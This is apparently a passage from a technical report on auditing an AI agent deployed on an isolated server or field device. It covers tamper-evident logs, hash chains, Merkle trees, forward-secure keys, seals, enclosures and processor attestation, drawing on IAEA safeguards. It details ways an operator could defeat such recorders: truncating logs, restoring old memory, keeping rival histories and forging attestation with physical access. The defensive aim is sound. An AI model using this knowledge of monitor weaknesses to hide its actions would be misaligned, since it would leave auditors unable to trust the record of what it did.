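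Neither design has had a full hardware test. Cankaya and colleagues have a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits per second, and they argue that existing network hardware is fast enough for the rest. Open questions in the overview include how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how much data each hash should cover. Both designs also need guards or sensors around the building, because a tap is useless if the operator can bypass it with another cable.

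### What still works on one server or a field device

The agent on the isolated server produces 400 MB of text a day, or about 37 kilobits per second on average, so even the software simulation would have a thousand times the speed needed. Cankaya and colleagues propose a first demonstration of about the same size, with one server running the model, one tap and one server for verification.

Deciding where to put the recorder is harder. The model, the harness and the files may all be on the same isolated server, in which case a tap on the outside records almost nothing. The simplest remedy is to move the harness to its own small computer. The model's traffic then crosses one cable and the tool calls cross another, and the auditor can record both.

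The data-centre designs also assume that hashes reach the auditor as the work happens, which prevents the operator from altering the record later. A disconnected server has no such link. Cankaya raises the possibility of a stand-in for the auditor in or near the operator's facility. A disconnected deployment would need something similar, a box that receives the hashes and keeps them safe until the auditor's next visit. Since no traffic leaves the site, the auditor could probably drop the header scrubbing and fixed timing, unless secret messages on the internal cables are a concern. Hashing and the optical splitter remain useful because the operator will still want to know exactly what the auditor's box receives.

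On a drone or a handheld device, the model and harness may share a single circuit board, with no cable to tap and little spare power. The most practical place for a recorder is probably where commands leave the board for the radio, the motors or the storage card. A recorder there would miss the model's text but capture what the device did. Auditors could collect the record by swapping the sealed recorder for a fresh one, as inspectors do with the battery-powered neutron detector, but if the device were lost, the record would be lost too.

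### Two capture points for the running example

For the isolated server, the best two places to record are the boundary between the harness and the model, and a gateway that all tool calls pass through. The gateway supplies the transfer log that the folder rule requires. The record at the model boundary shows what the agent received and proposed, and would reveal tool calls that the harness dropped.

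A recorder at the model boundary would store far too much if it saved every request in full, because the harness resends the whole list of messages at every step. If that list contains 20 earlier actions on average, each request includes 400 kB of old text, which adds up to 720 GB in 90 days. The recorder should save each new piece of text once, along with a hash of each full request. The auditor can then rebuild any request and check it against its hash. If the harness shortens or rewrites the history, the recorder must also store the changed text.

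At the gateway, 500 bytes per action is a reasonable allowance for recording the time, command, destination and exit code. The gateway should also keep the full text of calls and results, because the harness may shorten a result before the model receives it. The size and hash of a copied file are enough to check the folder rule.

| What the recorders keep | Calculation | Size for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
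| New text at the model boundary | 1.8 million × 20 kB | 36 GB |
| Text of tool calls and results at the gateway | roughly the same again at most | 36 GB |
| Details of each action at the gateway | 1.8 million × 500 bytes | 0.9 GB |
| One 32-byte hash per action at each point | 2 × 1.8 million × 32 bytes | 0.1 GB |
| Total | | about 73 GB |

The ratios in *Hearsay* lead to a similar estimate. The ledger there needed 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but in practice it took up 2.78 times their size because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the team kept each version. At those ratios, 36 GB of records would require a ledger of 39 GB or 100 GB. The delay was also small, about one millisecond per model call, while the agent takes an action every four seconds.

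Storage is cheap enough to give each of the two capture points its own box, with its own disk and power supply. The IAEA often does the same where nuclear material is hard to reach, covering a possible removal route with two devices chosen so that no single fault or trick can defeat both.

The operator and auditor also have to agree on what happens when a recorder fails. If tool calls physically pass through the gateway, a power failure there stops the agent. In the six-hour outage on day 41, the agent would have taken no actions instead of 5,000 unrecorded ones. A passive tap would let the agent keep working but leave a gap in the record. An office could probably tolerate the stoppage, especially if the gateway had 48 hours of backup power, as the IAEA's camera server does. A military unit would be much less likely to accept a recorder that can switch off its equipment, so its auditor may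 have to accept gaps in the record.

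## Signing and chaining records without a network

By the auditor's next visit, the two recorders on the isolated server would hold about 73 GB, and the oldest files would have been in the operator's building for 90 days. The auditor has to find out whether anyone has changed the files, using only the recorders' output and whatever the auditor kept from the last visit. Cryptography can do much of this with little computation, but it can't show that the recorders captured everything.

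### Hash chains

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any amount of data into a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

To build a hash chain, the recorder computes a value for each entry that also covers the value before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and the two bars join two pieces of data end to end. The last value depends on every entry and on their order. If someone edits entry 500,000, its chain value changes and so do the 1.3 million values after it.

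A chain alone offers little protection against the operator, because computing it requires no secret. Whoever edits entry 500,000 can recompute the rest of the chain in a few minutes, and the new chain will verify. To detect the edit, the auditor needs either a chain value from after that entry, copied before the edit was made, or a tag on each entry that the operator can't compute.

### Shared keys and key pairs

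A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that depends on both the data and a secret key:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(m)$$

The recorder and the auditor both hold the key $K$. The auditor recomputes the tag for the message $m$ and compares it with the recorder's tag. Someone who alters the message without knowing $K$ can't produce the matching tag.

A digital signature uses two keys instead. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result:

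$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{private}(m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{public}(m, s) = \text{valid or invalid}$$

The public key can't create signatures, so it doesn't need to be secret.

The difference between a MAC and a signature matters most in a dispute. Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, so an operator accused on the basis of a MAC can claim that the auditor forged the entry. A signature rules out that claim if the private key never left the recorder.

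Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, nevertheless started with shared keys for their remote seals. Coram, Hymel and colleagues explain in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* that the first model had to run on a battery for several years, and shared-key cryptography needs much less computing power. It also works on simpler electronics, which an inspectorate can more easily take apart and check for hidden features. Both advantages would apply to a recorder on a drone, but they matter less for the isolated server, which has mains power.

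### Signing close to the sensor

IAEA instruments have to sign data before it leaves their tamper-indicating housing. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) recommends signing as close to the sensor as possible, because a cable that carries unsigned data needs physical protection along its whole length. In one plant, designers put the digitising electronics far from the sensors and left the cables between them exposed. Correcting the mistake required several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit, with sealed junction boxes that inspectors then had to keep checking.

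Signed data can pass through the operator's cables and computers, since any change would be detectable. Tolk and colleagues know of at least one installation where the IAEA's data travels over the host country's network and stays on the host's machines. Similarly, the operator of the isolated server could store most of the 73 GB on its own disks. It could also wipe those disks, and a signature would help the auditor notice the loss but not prevent it.

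A signature covers only the text that reaches the recorder, so it doesn't protect against an operator who changes the text beforehand. Baldwin (2016) gives a nuclear example in *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*. If someone swaps the neutron source in a fuel measurement for one of a different strength, the instrument will sign correct readings that lead to a false conclusion. Baldwin adds that an instrument may also need to authenticate its inputs, such as settings and commands to start or stop. An agent recorder that obeyed unsigned commands to stop recording would be easy to defeat.

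### Managing keys for devices in the field

Coram and colleagues describe four generations of Sandia's seal, each of which fixes a weakness in how the previous one handled keys.

First-generation devices used two secret keys, one for encryption and one for authentication. Staff loaded both keys into each device and then into the inspectorate's computer, and an adversary could steal them anywhere along the way. Second-generation devices generated their own key pair for signing and kept the private key inside. But they sent their public keys to the inspectorate over the operator's network. An operator could replace a device's public key with its own, then intercept each later message, alter it and sign it again. The inspectorate would find every signature valid. Encryption made this attack much harder, but it still relied on a key that staff had loaded by hand.

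The third generation prevents the swap with a signing authority, a device that the inspectorate controls. Before a seal goes into the field, the authority signs the seal's public key in a secure place. The inspectorate can then accept that key over any network, and the main key pair it has to guard is the authority's own. In the fourth generation, the devices also use temporary key pairs to agree on new encryption keys, then discard the temporary pairs so that a thief who later extracts the permanent key can't decrypt old messages.

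The IAEA's surveillance camera works in much the same way. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), the camera signs each image, encrypts it, and stores it on a memory card. The camera has its own private key, and the inspectorate certifies the corresponding public key.

An auditor with two recorders in one building can do without a signing authority. In Baldwin's simpler method, the instrument generates its own key pair, and the auditor collects the public key in person when the instrument starts up. An auditor responsible for hundreds of devices would probably want a signing authority.

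Baldwin also says that if inspectors find any sign that someone has breached the housing, they can't trust any data recorded since the last good check, even if every signature is valid, because the intruder may have copied the private key. On the isolated server, one suspicious scratch could force the auditor to distrust all 1.8 million entries. Many devices erase their keys when they detect tampering, which reduces the risk of copying but doesn't protect against break-ins they miss.

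### Changing and erasing keys

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to limit the damage that doesn't depend on detecting the intruder. The recorder changes its key after every entry and destroys the old one. Without the encryption steps, the method is:

$$Y_j = H(Y_{j-1} \,\|\, D_j)$$
$$Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$$
$$A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

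$D_j$ is the data in entry $j$, $Y_j$ is its hash-chain value, $Z_j$ is its tag, and $A_j$ is the key for that entry alone. The auditor receives the first key, $A_0$, before recording starts. After writing each entry, the recorder computes the next key and permanently deletes the current one.

Suppose an intruder opens the recorder just after entry 1,000,000. The intruder finds the key for the next entry but can't compute the earlier keys from it, because the hash function can't be run backwards. The intruder can therefore delete old entries but can't write replacements with valid tags. The auditor can start from $A_0$, recompute every key and check every tag. This protection depends on the recorder deleting its old keys, which takes care because flash storage often retains old copies.

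The method cannot make entries written after the break-in trustworthy, because the intruder then holds the current key and can make the recorder write anything. Schneier and Kelsey regard this as a limit on any security measure.

They also point out that a careful intruder could log a fake attack hours after the real one, so the auditor can't rely on the log to date the break-in. This removes much of the benefit, because if the auditor finds a broken seal on day 90 and doesn't know when it broke, any of the 1.8 million entries could be false, just as under Baldwin's rule. A sensor that writes an entry as soon as the housing opens would supply a date. The intruder couldn't alter that entry once its key was gone, but could still delete it.

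### Deleting the newest entries

Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes the truncation attack, in which an intruder cuts off the last few minutes of a log, including the tamper alarm, leaving a shorter but valid log. Each value in a hash chain protects the entries before it, so the auditor won't notice the cut without another way to know how long the log should be.

Their solution is to replace the separate tags with one running tag:

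$$\mu_i = H(\mu_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{MAC}_{A_i}(L_i))$$

$L_i$ is entry $i$. After each update, the recorder erases the old key and the previous running tag. An intruder who finds $\mu_i$ can't work back to the tag from five entries earlier, and so has no valid tag for a log with the last five entries removed. In Ma and Tsudik's scheme, the recorder also writes a fixed opening entry and a closing entry. If the whole log disappears, or recording stops without a closing entry, the auditor can see that something went wrong.

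They found another weakness in the 1998 design. An intruder can alter old entries, recompute the chain and put valid tags on everything from the break-in onwards, including the last entry. Schneier and Kelsey had argued that one correct tag authenticates all the entries before it, but an auditor who checks only the last tag will accept the altered log. Checking every tag exposes the change, because the old tags no longer match. A computer can check 1.8 million tags in very little time, so there is no good reason to check only the last one.

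Both methods as described so far use a shared key, which again lets the auditor forge entries. Ma and Tsudik also built versions that use digital signatures. The fastest needed under 6 milliseconds per entry on a laptop of the time, which is easily fast enough for the isolated server.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To check a single entry against the end of a hash chain, the auditor has to go through all the values in between. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. If $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the hashes of four entries, the root is:

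$$M = H\big(H(x_1 \,\|\, x_2) \,\|\, H(x_3 \,\|\, x_4)\big)$$

To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the operator gives the auditor the entry, the hash $x_4$, and the combined hash of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with a trusted copy. This is called an inclusion proof, and it needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with 1.8 million entries has 21 levels, because $2^{21}$ is about 2.1 million, so a proof takes 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The auditor can confirm that an entry is in the tree without seeing any of the others, which should make the process easier for an operator with secrets to accept.

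The saving grows with the size of the log. Crosby and Wallach estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a classic hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million, whereas their prototype needed 3 KB. Their version of the tree can also prove that a newer root extends an older one. The operator supplies a small set of hashes, which the auditor uses to compute both roots. If both match, the older entries are unchanged and the auditor doesn't have to read them again.

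### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put several of these tools together for AI agents in September 2026. Their program stores eight kinds of information about each action:

- the tool call that the model proposed
- the policy checks that ran, and their verdicts
- any human approval, with the approver's identity
- the command that actually ran
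- its effects, including errors
- the sources the agent had used, and whether it was working in a test or a live environment
- the versions of the code involved
- any other agent that had delegated the task

It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because the format varies between providers and some providers may forbid customers from logging it. A recorder at the model boundary, like the one proposed for the isolated server, would keep any reasoning that appears in the model's output.

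The program links events in a hash chain and groups them into epochs, which contain 100 events each in the main tests. Each epoch $t$ has its own Merkle root $M_t$, and a second chain links the epochs:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

If someone removes a whole epoch, the next one no longer fits.

The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Over the 90 days, 1.8 million events would take less than a minute and a half of computing and about 0.92 GB of storage, roughly what the gateway's details would need anyway. Sealing an epoch takes longer, around 30 milliseconds, mostly because of the signature.

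The team then tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events, trying each kind of attack at ten positions.

| Protection | Edited events caught | Deleted events caught | Reordered events caught | Rival histories caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both, with epoch roots on a public blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

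The chain missed changes to the last event because no event followed it. These results confirm that the design works as intended, but they provide little evidence of how well it would resist a skilled attacker. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the removal of the newest events after a break-in requires copies on another machine, and they state that completeness is not a goal.

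The last row of the table depends on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. The program publishes each epoch root there as a checkpoint. At the prices the team assumed, doing this for 1.8 million events would cost about $41. An isolated server can't publish checkpoints, so an intruder could rewrite up to 90 days of records, compared with at most the last 100 actions, or about seven minutes of work, on a connected server.

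The main advantage of a blockchain is that the parties to a dispute don't need to agree beforehand on a neutral holder for the checkpoints. An operator that has accepted inspections already has an auditor who can hold them, so the main loss offline is speed.

### Checkpoints without a network

The simplest substitute is a checkpoint that the auditor carries away. At each visit, the auditor copies down the latest root, which takes 32 bytes, or 64 characters on paper. After that, nobody can change an earlier entry without contradicting the auditor's copy, even with all the recorder's keys. The checkpoint doesn't protect entries made after the visit, so an operator that takes over the recorder the next morning has 89 days to write and rewrite new entries before the auditor returns.

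More frequent checkpoints would help. If an official from another body copied one down every week, at most 140,000 actions would be exposed at a time. Schneier and Kelsey's method can also work with couriers carrying disks or someone reading a hash aloud over the telephone.

Another option is a one-way link, usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at the server's end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back in. Sending a checkpoint every ten minutes would use less than 5 kB of data a day and reduce the exposed period almost to what a blockchain allows. Strictly speaking, the deployment would no longer be disconnected. A classified site may well refuse the link because 32 random-looking bytes could hide a stolen secret, though this is less of a concern if the operator can recompute each hash before it leaves, as in the data-centre designs. The operator could also cut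 the fibre and call it a fault, but the auditor would notice the missing checkpoints within minutes and could visit early.

Changing keys doesn't stop an operator from restoring an old copy of the recorder's memory, but a counter that can't be turned back exposes it. An operator could copy the entire memory on day 80, let the agent break the rules for ten days, and restore the copy just before the auditor arrives. The log, the current key and the running tag would all match, because they were genuine on day 80. But if a protected chip adds one to the counter for each epoch of 100 actions, and the recorder writes the number into the log, the counter will read 18,000 on day 90 while the restored log stops at 16,000.

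The counter tracks only the number of epochs, not their contents, so an intruder who controls the recorder can fill new epochs with made-up records of harmless activity as the counter advances. A crash between raising the counter and saving the epoch would also leave a gap, even if no one had tampered with the records.

The recorder can also write a "still running" entry at regular intervals. One per minute would add 129,600 entries in 90 days, or about 66 MB at 512 bytes each. This overhead is negligible here, although Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes resources on most systems. An intruder who deletes the entries from the ten minutes before a break-in can't forge replacements, because the keys for those minutes no longer exist, so the gap remains.

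An intruder can keep writing regular entries after the break-in, and a gap in them looks the same whether tampering or a power cut caused it. The entries also show only that the recorder was on, not that the agent's traffic was still passing through it.

### Two rival histories

Someone who has the recorder's keys can keep two logs that start the same and then diverge. An operator with these keys could show one log to the auditor and the other to the developer, or choose the more flattering one before the visit. Each log is valid by itself, which explains the zeros in the last column of the table.

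Several people who receive checkpoints can expose the trick by comparing them, and Crosby and Wallach's design relies on their doing so. A single auditor sees only one history and has nothing to compare it with. Crosby and Wallach also warn that if a logger knows nobody will audit a new entry, any tampering with that entry will go undiscovered. They therefore call for frequent audits, but visits 90 days apart are infrequent.

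A second recorder can partly make up for this. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that regularly log each other's latest chain values. If the two recorders on the isolated server did this every minute, a false history in one would not match the chain values saved in the other. The operator would have to break into both and falsify their logs consistently, which is harder but not impossible.

### Clocks without network time

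A hash chain fixes the order of the entries but not their times. The auditor also needs the times, for instance to check that a claim about 90 days covers 90 days. Most computers correct their clocks over a network, which an isolated recorder can't do. An ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts by about two and a half minutes in 90 days, long enough for the agent to take around 36 actions. The auditor can measure the drift at each visit and correct for it.

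Deliberate changes are a greater concern. Baldwin suggests putting a clock inside the tamper-indicating housing and requiring a signature on any time signal from outside. He also wants every block of signed data to include a counter or a time stamp, because otherwise the operator could record genuine data from a quiet day and play it back later.

An entry that contains a signed time signal can't be older than the signal, but it could be much newer, because the operator may have held the signal back before delivering it. Showing that an entry existed before a certain time requires someone outside the operator's control to have received a checkpoint covering it by then. The auditor can bound the whole interval by leaving a fresh random number for the recorder to include in its first entry, then collecting a checkpoint at the next visit. For times in between, the auditor has to rely on the recorder's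 clock, unless checkpoints were sent off-site during the interval. Comparing two recorders also helps, because in Schneier and Kelsey's exchange each machine checks the other's time stamp and logs any disagreement.

### If an algorithm fails

A recorder may stay in the field longer than its cryptography stays secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected.

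Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster. It also wants them to be able to swap one algorithm for another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). An auditor buying recorders now should therefore choose a NIST post-quantum signature and make sure it can be replaced. The replacement procedure needs its own protection, since an operator could use it to install a weaker algorithm.

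Hash chains, Merkle trees and MACs don't depend on the mathematics behind most public-key signatures, and they may well remain secure for longer. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) argued in July that language models would not break shared-key cryptography, noting that Anthropic's new attack on the standard cipher AES covered only seven of its ten rounds. His forecast predates the December announcement, so it would be unwise to rely on it too heavily. Hash functions can fail too. Schneier and Kelsey suggested SHA-1 in 1998, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

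An auditor's own checkpoints give some protection if a signature scheme is broken. If the recorder's scheme failed in 2030, a forger could sign new versions of entries from 2026, but their hashes wouldn't match the 64 characters the auditor wrote down in 2026.

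## Seals, enclosures and hardware that shows tampering

Signatures don't help if the operator can copy the recorder's private key or change the text before the recorder signs it. The auditor therefore needs a physical boundary around both the key and the point where the recorder reads the signal, and a way to find out later whether anyone crossed it.

Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, also warn that attackers can alter a radiation detector's electronics or extract its keys, and that designers often assume the sensor can be trusted. They propose a sensor made of passive material that doesn't depend on secure electronics. There is no obvious equivalent for capturing text, so an AI recorder has to rely on boxes and seals.

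### Passive and active seals

A seal lets an inspector tell later that someone got into a container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. A sealing system has three parts: the container, a wire or other fastening, and the seal that closes it. The IAEA states that inspectors must examine all three, since an intact seal means little if someone has cut through the back of the container.

Passive seals need no power. The IAEA's metal cup seal, which dates from the 1960s, is two pieces of metal that snap together over the ends of a wire. Before using one, staff scratch and solder the inside and photograph the marks, so that nobody can cut the seal off and fit an identical one. Months or years later, an inspector removes the seal and takes it to Vienna for comparison with the photographs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the materials cost about a dollar, but examining returned seals occupies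 about two staff, who judge partly by look and feel. The IAEA has adopted a replacement with a unique etched pattern, which inspectors can photograph on site and compare with three reference pictures.

Active seals use power to monitor the fastening continuously and log each opening. They can cost a few thousand dollars, compared with about a hundred for one passive type that uses optical fibre. The extra cost may well be worthwhile for a behavioral record, because an active seal can show when a break-in happened if the intruder couldn't change its log.

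### The electronic optical seal

The IAEA's 2011 handbook describes an electronic optical sealing system that sends laser pulses around a loop of optical fibre about every 125 milliseconds. The IAEA knew of no way to splice the fibre between pulses. If someone opens the loop, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. The agent on the isolated server acts about once every four seconds, so a seal with an accurate clock could show which two actions an opening fell between.

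The seal also has to protect its own electronics. Small switches detect the opening of the housing, and a foil of fine wire lining the entire inside detects drilling. If either detects an intrusion, the seal deletes its authentication and encryption keys. The seal is then unusable, and an intruder can't use the keys to forge a convincing log.

Two lithium AA batteries run the seal for about two years. They sit in an outer housing, so staff can change them without opening the protected part. A separate internal battery lasts about ten years and gives the seal enough power to erase its keys even if the AA batteries are dead. Without it, an operator could let the AA batteries run down and then open the case with the keys still intact.

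The fibre can be more than a kilometre long, and up to 32 seals can share one connection. The operator's staff may attach a seal if an inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it. A similar arrangement would be useful when a server needs a new fan between inspections.

Key erasure would also soften Baldwin's rule that a breach casts doubt on everything since the last good check. If the recorder erased its key before the intruder could reach it, the entries it had already signed are still good evidence, and the auditor can check them with the public key.

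But erasure also stops the recorder from signing anything new. If a technician dropped the box on day 10 and set off the sensor, the remaining 80 days would have no valid signatures. A guilty operator might trigger the sensor to prevent a verdict. The sensor should therefore tolerate ordinary knocks, and the parties need to agree in advance how an operator must account for an erasure.

### Enclosures and the camera's sealed core

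A seal on a cabinet door can't detect a hole in the side. Tamper-indicating enclosures address this by making the whole surface show damage. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several kinds. Cutting through the thin outer layer of anodized aluminium exposes the bare metal underneath. Glass and ceramic shatter into pieces that are hard to reassemble. IAEA equipment cabinets have a powder-based paint that makes repairs easier to see. If the operator owns the container and won't allow a coating, inspectors can measure how electric currents flow through its metal walls and compare the result with an earlier reading.

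These passive enclosures are fairly cheap and need no power, but they get scratched in normal use, and an inspector must be able to reach every side. Active enclosures use optical fibres, conductive fabric, or light and pressure sensors. They can cover a large cabinet or even a room, but they need power. If an intruder could restore the original conditions, for example by making a dark box dark again, the enclosure also needs an authenticated log.

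The IAEA's current surveillance cameras combine several of these methods. According to the IAEA, each has a secure core with an active tamper-indicating mechanism, which protects the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic secrets. Three layers of cryptography protect the images. Because the sensor is inside the core, no exposed cable carries unsigned images. Other companies can replace parts outside the core without affecting the data's authenticity.

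A recorder for the isolated server could follow the same plan. Its core would contain the network interface, the hashing and signing electronics, the clock, the counter and the private key. The data on the disks is signed, so the disks could stay outside the core, where the operator can replace a faulty one.

### Independent vulnerability assessment

The IAEA has an independent body assess every sealing system it authorises, as well as its unattended monitoring systems, so that weaknesses can be dealt with. Independence is important because designers are likely to test for the attacks they already anticipated.

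Smartt and Gastelum say that newly available technology could help attackers defeat both seals and enclosures, leaving inspectors at a disadvantage. They add that enclosures matter as much as seals but researchers have studied them less. Their warning about new technology is expert judgement, not a measured failure rate, but Cankaya reaches a similar view about AI verification. He does not expect full protection against a highly capable adversary in the near future, and treats seals as one layer alongside cameras, sensors or guards.

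He also points out that an operator can practise in secret on replicas and attempt only the attacks that work reliably. Assessors therefore have to assume that the attacker owns several copies of the recorder and has plenty of time.

An enclosure should cover every surface, and damage to it should be obvious without an inspector's subjective judgment. Engineers at Sandia have built a prototype seal that turns dark brown when damage lets in oxygen. The change is usually very easy to see within 24 hours and can't be reversed. That is fast enough for an auditor who visits every 90 days, though slow for an alarm.

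### Remote attestation on an isolated machine

The server's processor may also provide evidence. Many recent processors have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, which shields a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from administrators. It also supports remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement of what software is running.

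*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes such a system for AI. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the result. The system encrypts the links between the main processor and the graphics processors that run the model. It also encrypts the links between the graphics processors themselves, which matters because large models often need several. Four months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) had listed the lack of such multi-processor protection as a central limitation.

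Attestation doesn't need a live network link. On an isolated server, it could work like this:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software when it starts.
2. The auditor supplies a fresh random number, so that the operator can't replay an old statement.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, brought along on a disk, and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

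A statement made during the visit doesn't cover the previous 90 days, because the operator could load the approved model that morning. The gateway could cover that period by requesting statements at random times, on average once an hour, and storing the replies. That would be about 2,160 statements, probably around 10 MB in total. The operator could still swap models between requests, but it wouldn't know when the next request was due.

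*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the processor's design, trust in its manufacturer, and up-to-date reference values for the approved software. An agency that keeps retraining its model would have to register the hash of each new version, or the auditor would have nothing to check that version against. One advantage of checking late is that the auditor can take account of any flaw made public in the meantime.

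The hardware measures the software at launch, so the statement may also not reflect later changes, such as an agent rewriting part of its harness. Even an accurate statement doesn't show what the agent did.

### What the operator's physical access changes

Attestation is much weaker when the suspect has the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated practical attacks that someone with physical access can carry out on current protected modes. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that on some processors such an attacker can obtain the signing key and forge attestation statements. Preventing this requires hardware changes, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

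This was partly a deliberate trade-off by manufacturers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers built these modes to resist software attacks, and that the trend has been to accept less physical resistance in exchange for speed. An auditor therefore has to judge the machine's surroundings separately from its attestation.

Sakurai proposes that a trusted organisation certify the identity number of each processor in its care. Anyone who receives an attestation statement can then check that it came from a machine in, say, a well-guarded data centre. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. But the scheme assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, and in a disconnected deployment that organisation is the operator.

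The auditor could adapt the idea by recording the processor's identity number on the first visit and sealing the server's case. A statement from a different processor wouldn't match the recorded number, and physically tampering with the original should leave evidence on the seal. Attestation would depend on the seal, so it would be a useful addition to the recorders but not a replacement.

A trusted platform module is a security chip that stores keys apart from the main processor, but Sakurai warns that it introduces its own weaknesses, including a published attack that needs no physical access.

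Ansari argues that AI hardware should follow the IAEA's model and aim to show tampering, because no device can resist every attack. Making cheating more expensive than complying is enough to deter companies and most non-state groups. Governments can use specialist laboratories to attack individual chips, but attacking thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore worries more about a flaw inserted during manufacture.

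That reasoning suits large data centres better than an isolated server, where a government would have to defeat only two recorders. Ansari also discusses a proposed processor whose enclosure would erase the chip's secrets and permanently disable it if someone broke in. Its designers say that achieving high physical security could take several years.

### Why nobody can certify a complex chip

Besides tampering by the operator, the auditor has to consider that the device may have been rigged from the start. Arms control researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s because inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. To do this, they need a machine that keeps its measurements secret and displays only "pass" or "fail".

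The host must be sure that the machine doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch. A Princeton researcher quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) pointed out that a country that builds the machine and controls the room can make it show a green light at will. An AI recorder raises the same two concerns, with the operator in the host's position and the auditor in the inspector's.

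Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable and widely accepted system. The basic difficulty is inspecting the chips. Cankaya cites a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. He also cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip without adding circuits or changing the layout, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

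### Very simple devices

One reply is to use electronics simple enough to check. Kütt and Glaser built their machine around an Apple IIe computer and its 6502 processor, a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in modern processors. Their program is about 4,000 bytes long. They argue that nobody making chips forty years ago would have hidden a flaw to defeat an inspection system that didn't exist yet. The machine clearly distinguished a valid test object from a slightly different one in tests that measured each object 150 times, with each measurement taking two or three minutes.

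In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) go further and remove all digital processors and software. Their circuit has about 500 separate parts, mostly common ones such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. The raw, sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping, and they leave the certification procedure to future work.

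An AI recorder can't be quite that simple. With 20 earlier actions in each request, the harness sends the model about 420 kB every four seconds, or about 100 kB per second. A 6502 at 1 MHz would have about ten clock cycles for each byte, far too few to compute SHA-256. A small fixed-function circuit could easily hash data at that rate, but would be harder to inspect. Simplicity probably helps most with the parts that direct the data, such as the optical splitter, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

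### Duplicate devices from rival suppliers

Cankaya recommends using two devices, one from the operator's supply chain and one from the auditor's, instead of seeking a single chip that both sides trust. Both devices would receive the same data, and the two sides would compare the hashes. If a hidden flaw changed one device's output, the hashes would not match. To falsify the record unnoticed, an attacker would have to make both devices produce the same wrong answer.

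Comparing devices from two suppliers is the most practical safeguard for a hashing recorder, because two correct devices must give identical results for the same input. The comparison is less useful if both suppliers bought the same faulty component. A mismatch also doesn't show which device is wrong, or whether anyone cheated. Cankaya wants the parties to test for common faults and agree on an investigation procedure first. Otherwise, cheats could blame malfunctions, and honest operators could be accused over a random hardware error.

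### Random removal for laboratory inspection

Inspectors can also choose devices at random and take them away. Geelhood (2001), in design guidelines for inspection equipment, recommends privately testing duplicate or randomly selected systems. In a 2010 exercise by the UK and Norway (UK government, 2012), the host supplied and operated the inspection equipment to protect its secrets, but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection.

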